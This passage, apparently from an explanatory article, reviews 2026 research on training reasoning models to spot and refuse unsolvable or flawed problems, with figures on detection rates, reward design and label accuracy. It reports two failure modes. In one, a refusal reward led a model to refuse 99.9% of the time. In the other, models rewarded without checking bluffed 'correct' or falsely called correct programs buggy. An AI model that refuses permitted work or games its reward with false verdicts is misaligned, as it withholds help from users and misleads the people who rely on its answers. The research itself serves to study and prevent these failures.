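Training on solvable problems alone does not always reduce refusals, though. Without the penalty, it raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 38.8% to 62.6%. For Llama3-8B, it cut the rate from 34.6% to 4.1%, much like the results of Shi and colleagues. The effect depends on the model and the training setup, so a builder would have to measure it.

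Two studies from 2026 suggest that adding unsolvable problems to training need not harm other skills. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* trained two models on questions with missing premises. The share of hard competition problems that the models solved within eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9% for one and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the other. *Abstain-R1* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, trained to recognize unanswerable questions, could match or outperform much larger models at recognizing them. Larger models without such training were not consistently better.

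A badly chosen reward can instead teach a solver to refuse almost everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this in agents that search for information rather than solve mathematics problems. A reward of 0.05 for refusing, compared with 1 for a correct answer in a typical setup, led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. A guaranteed 0.05 is more than the expected reward from an attempt with less than a 5% chance of success, and many attempts may be that unlikely to succeed early in training.

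Training on problems labeled "unsolvable" also requires more accurate labels than deleting them does. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, the judge flagged 340 as unsolvable, but 70 of those were sound. If a builder keeps the flagged problems as examples of unsolvable ones, training rewards the solver for rejecting a sound problem in about a fifth of them. The judge also labeled 30 unsolvable problems as solvable. Under UnsolvableRL's rules, a solver that correctly objected to one of those would lose half a point.

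For formal statements, a builder can avoid relying on the judge by rewarding a proof of either the statement or its negation. False statements are then useful too, because the solver can earn a reward by refuting them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar rule on logic puzzles in which a program could check a certificate for either verdict. When they rewarded only valid certificates, the model gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the puzzles whose goal could not be derived.

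They also studied what happens when a model is rewarded for one verdict without checking whether it is right. The model had to either call a program correct or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed. Saying "correct" always earned a reward of b. A counterexample earned r if it worked, which happened in a share p of attempts. On a buggy program, an honest attempt therefore earned pr on average, while falsely saying "correct" earned b. If p is 70% and b is 1, r must be more than about 1.43 for the honest attempt to earn more on average.

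Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. But when an attempted counterexample earned three times as much reward on average as "correct", two models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.
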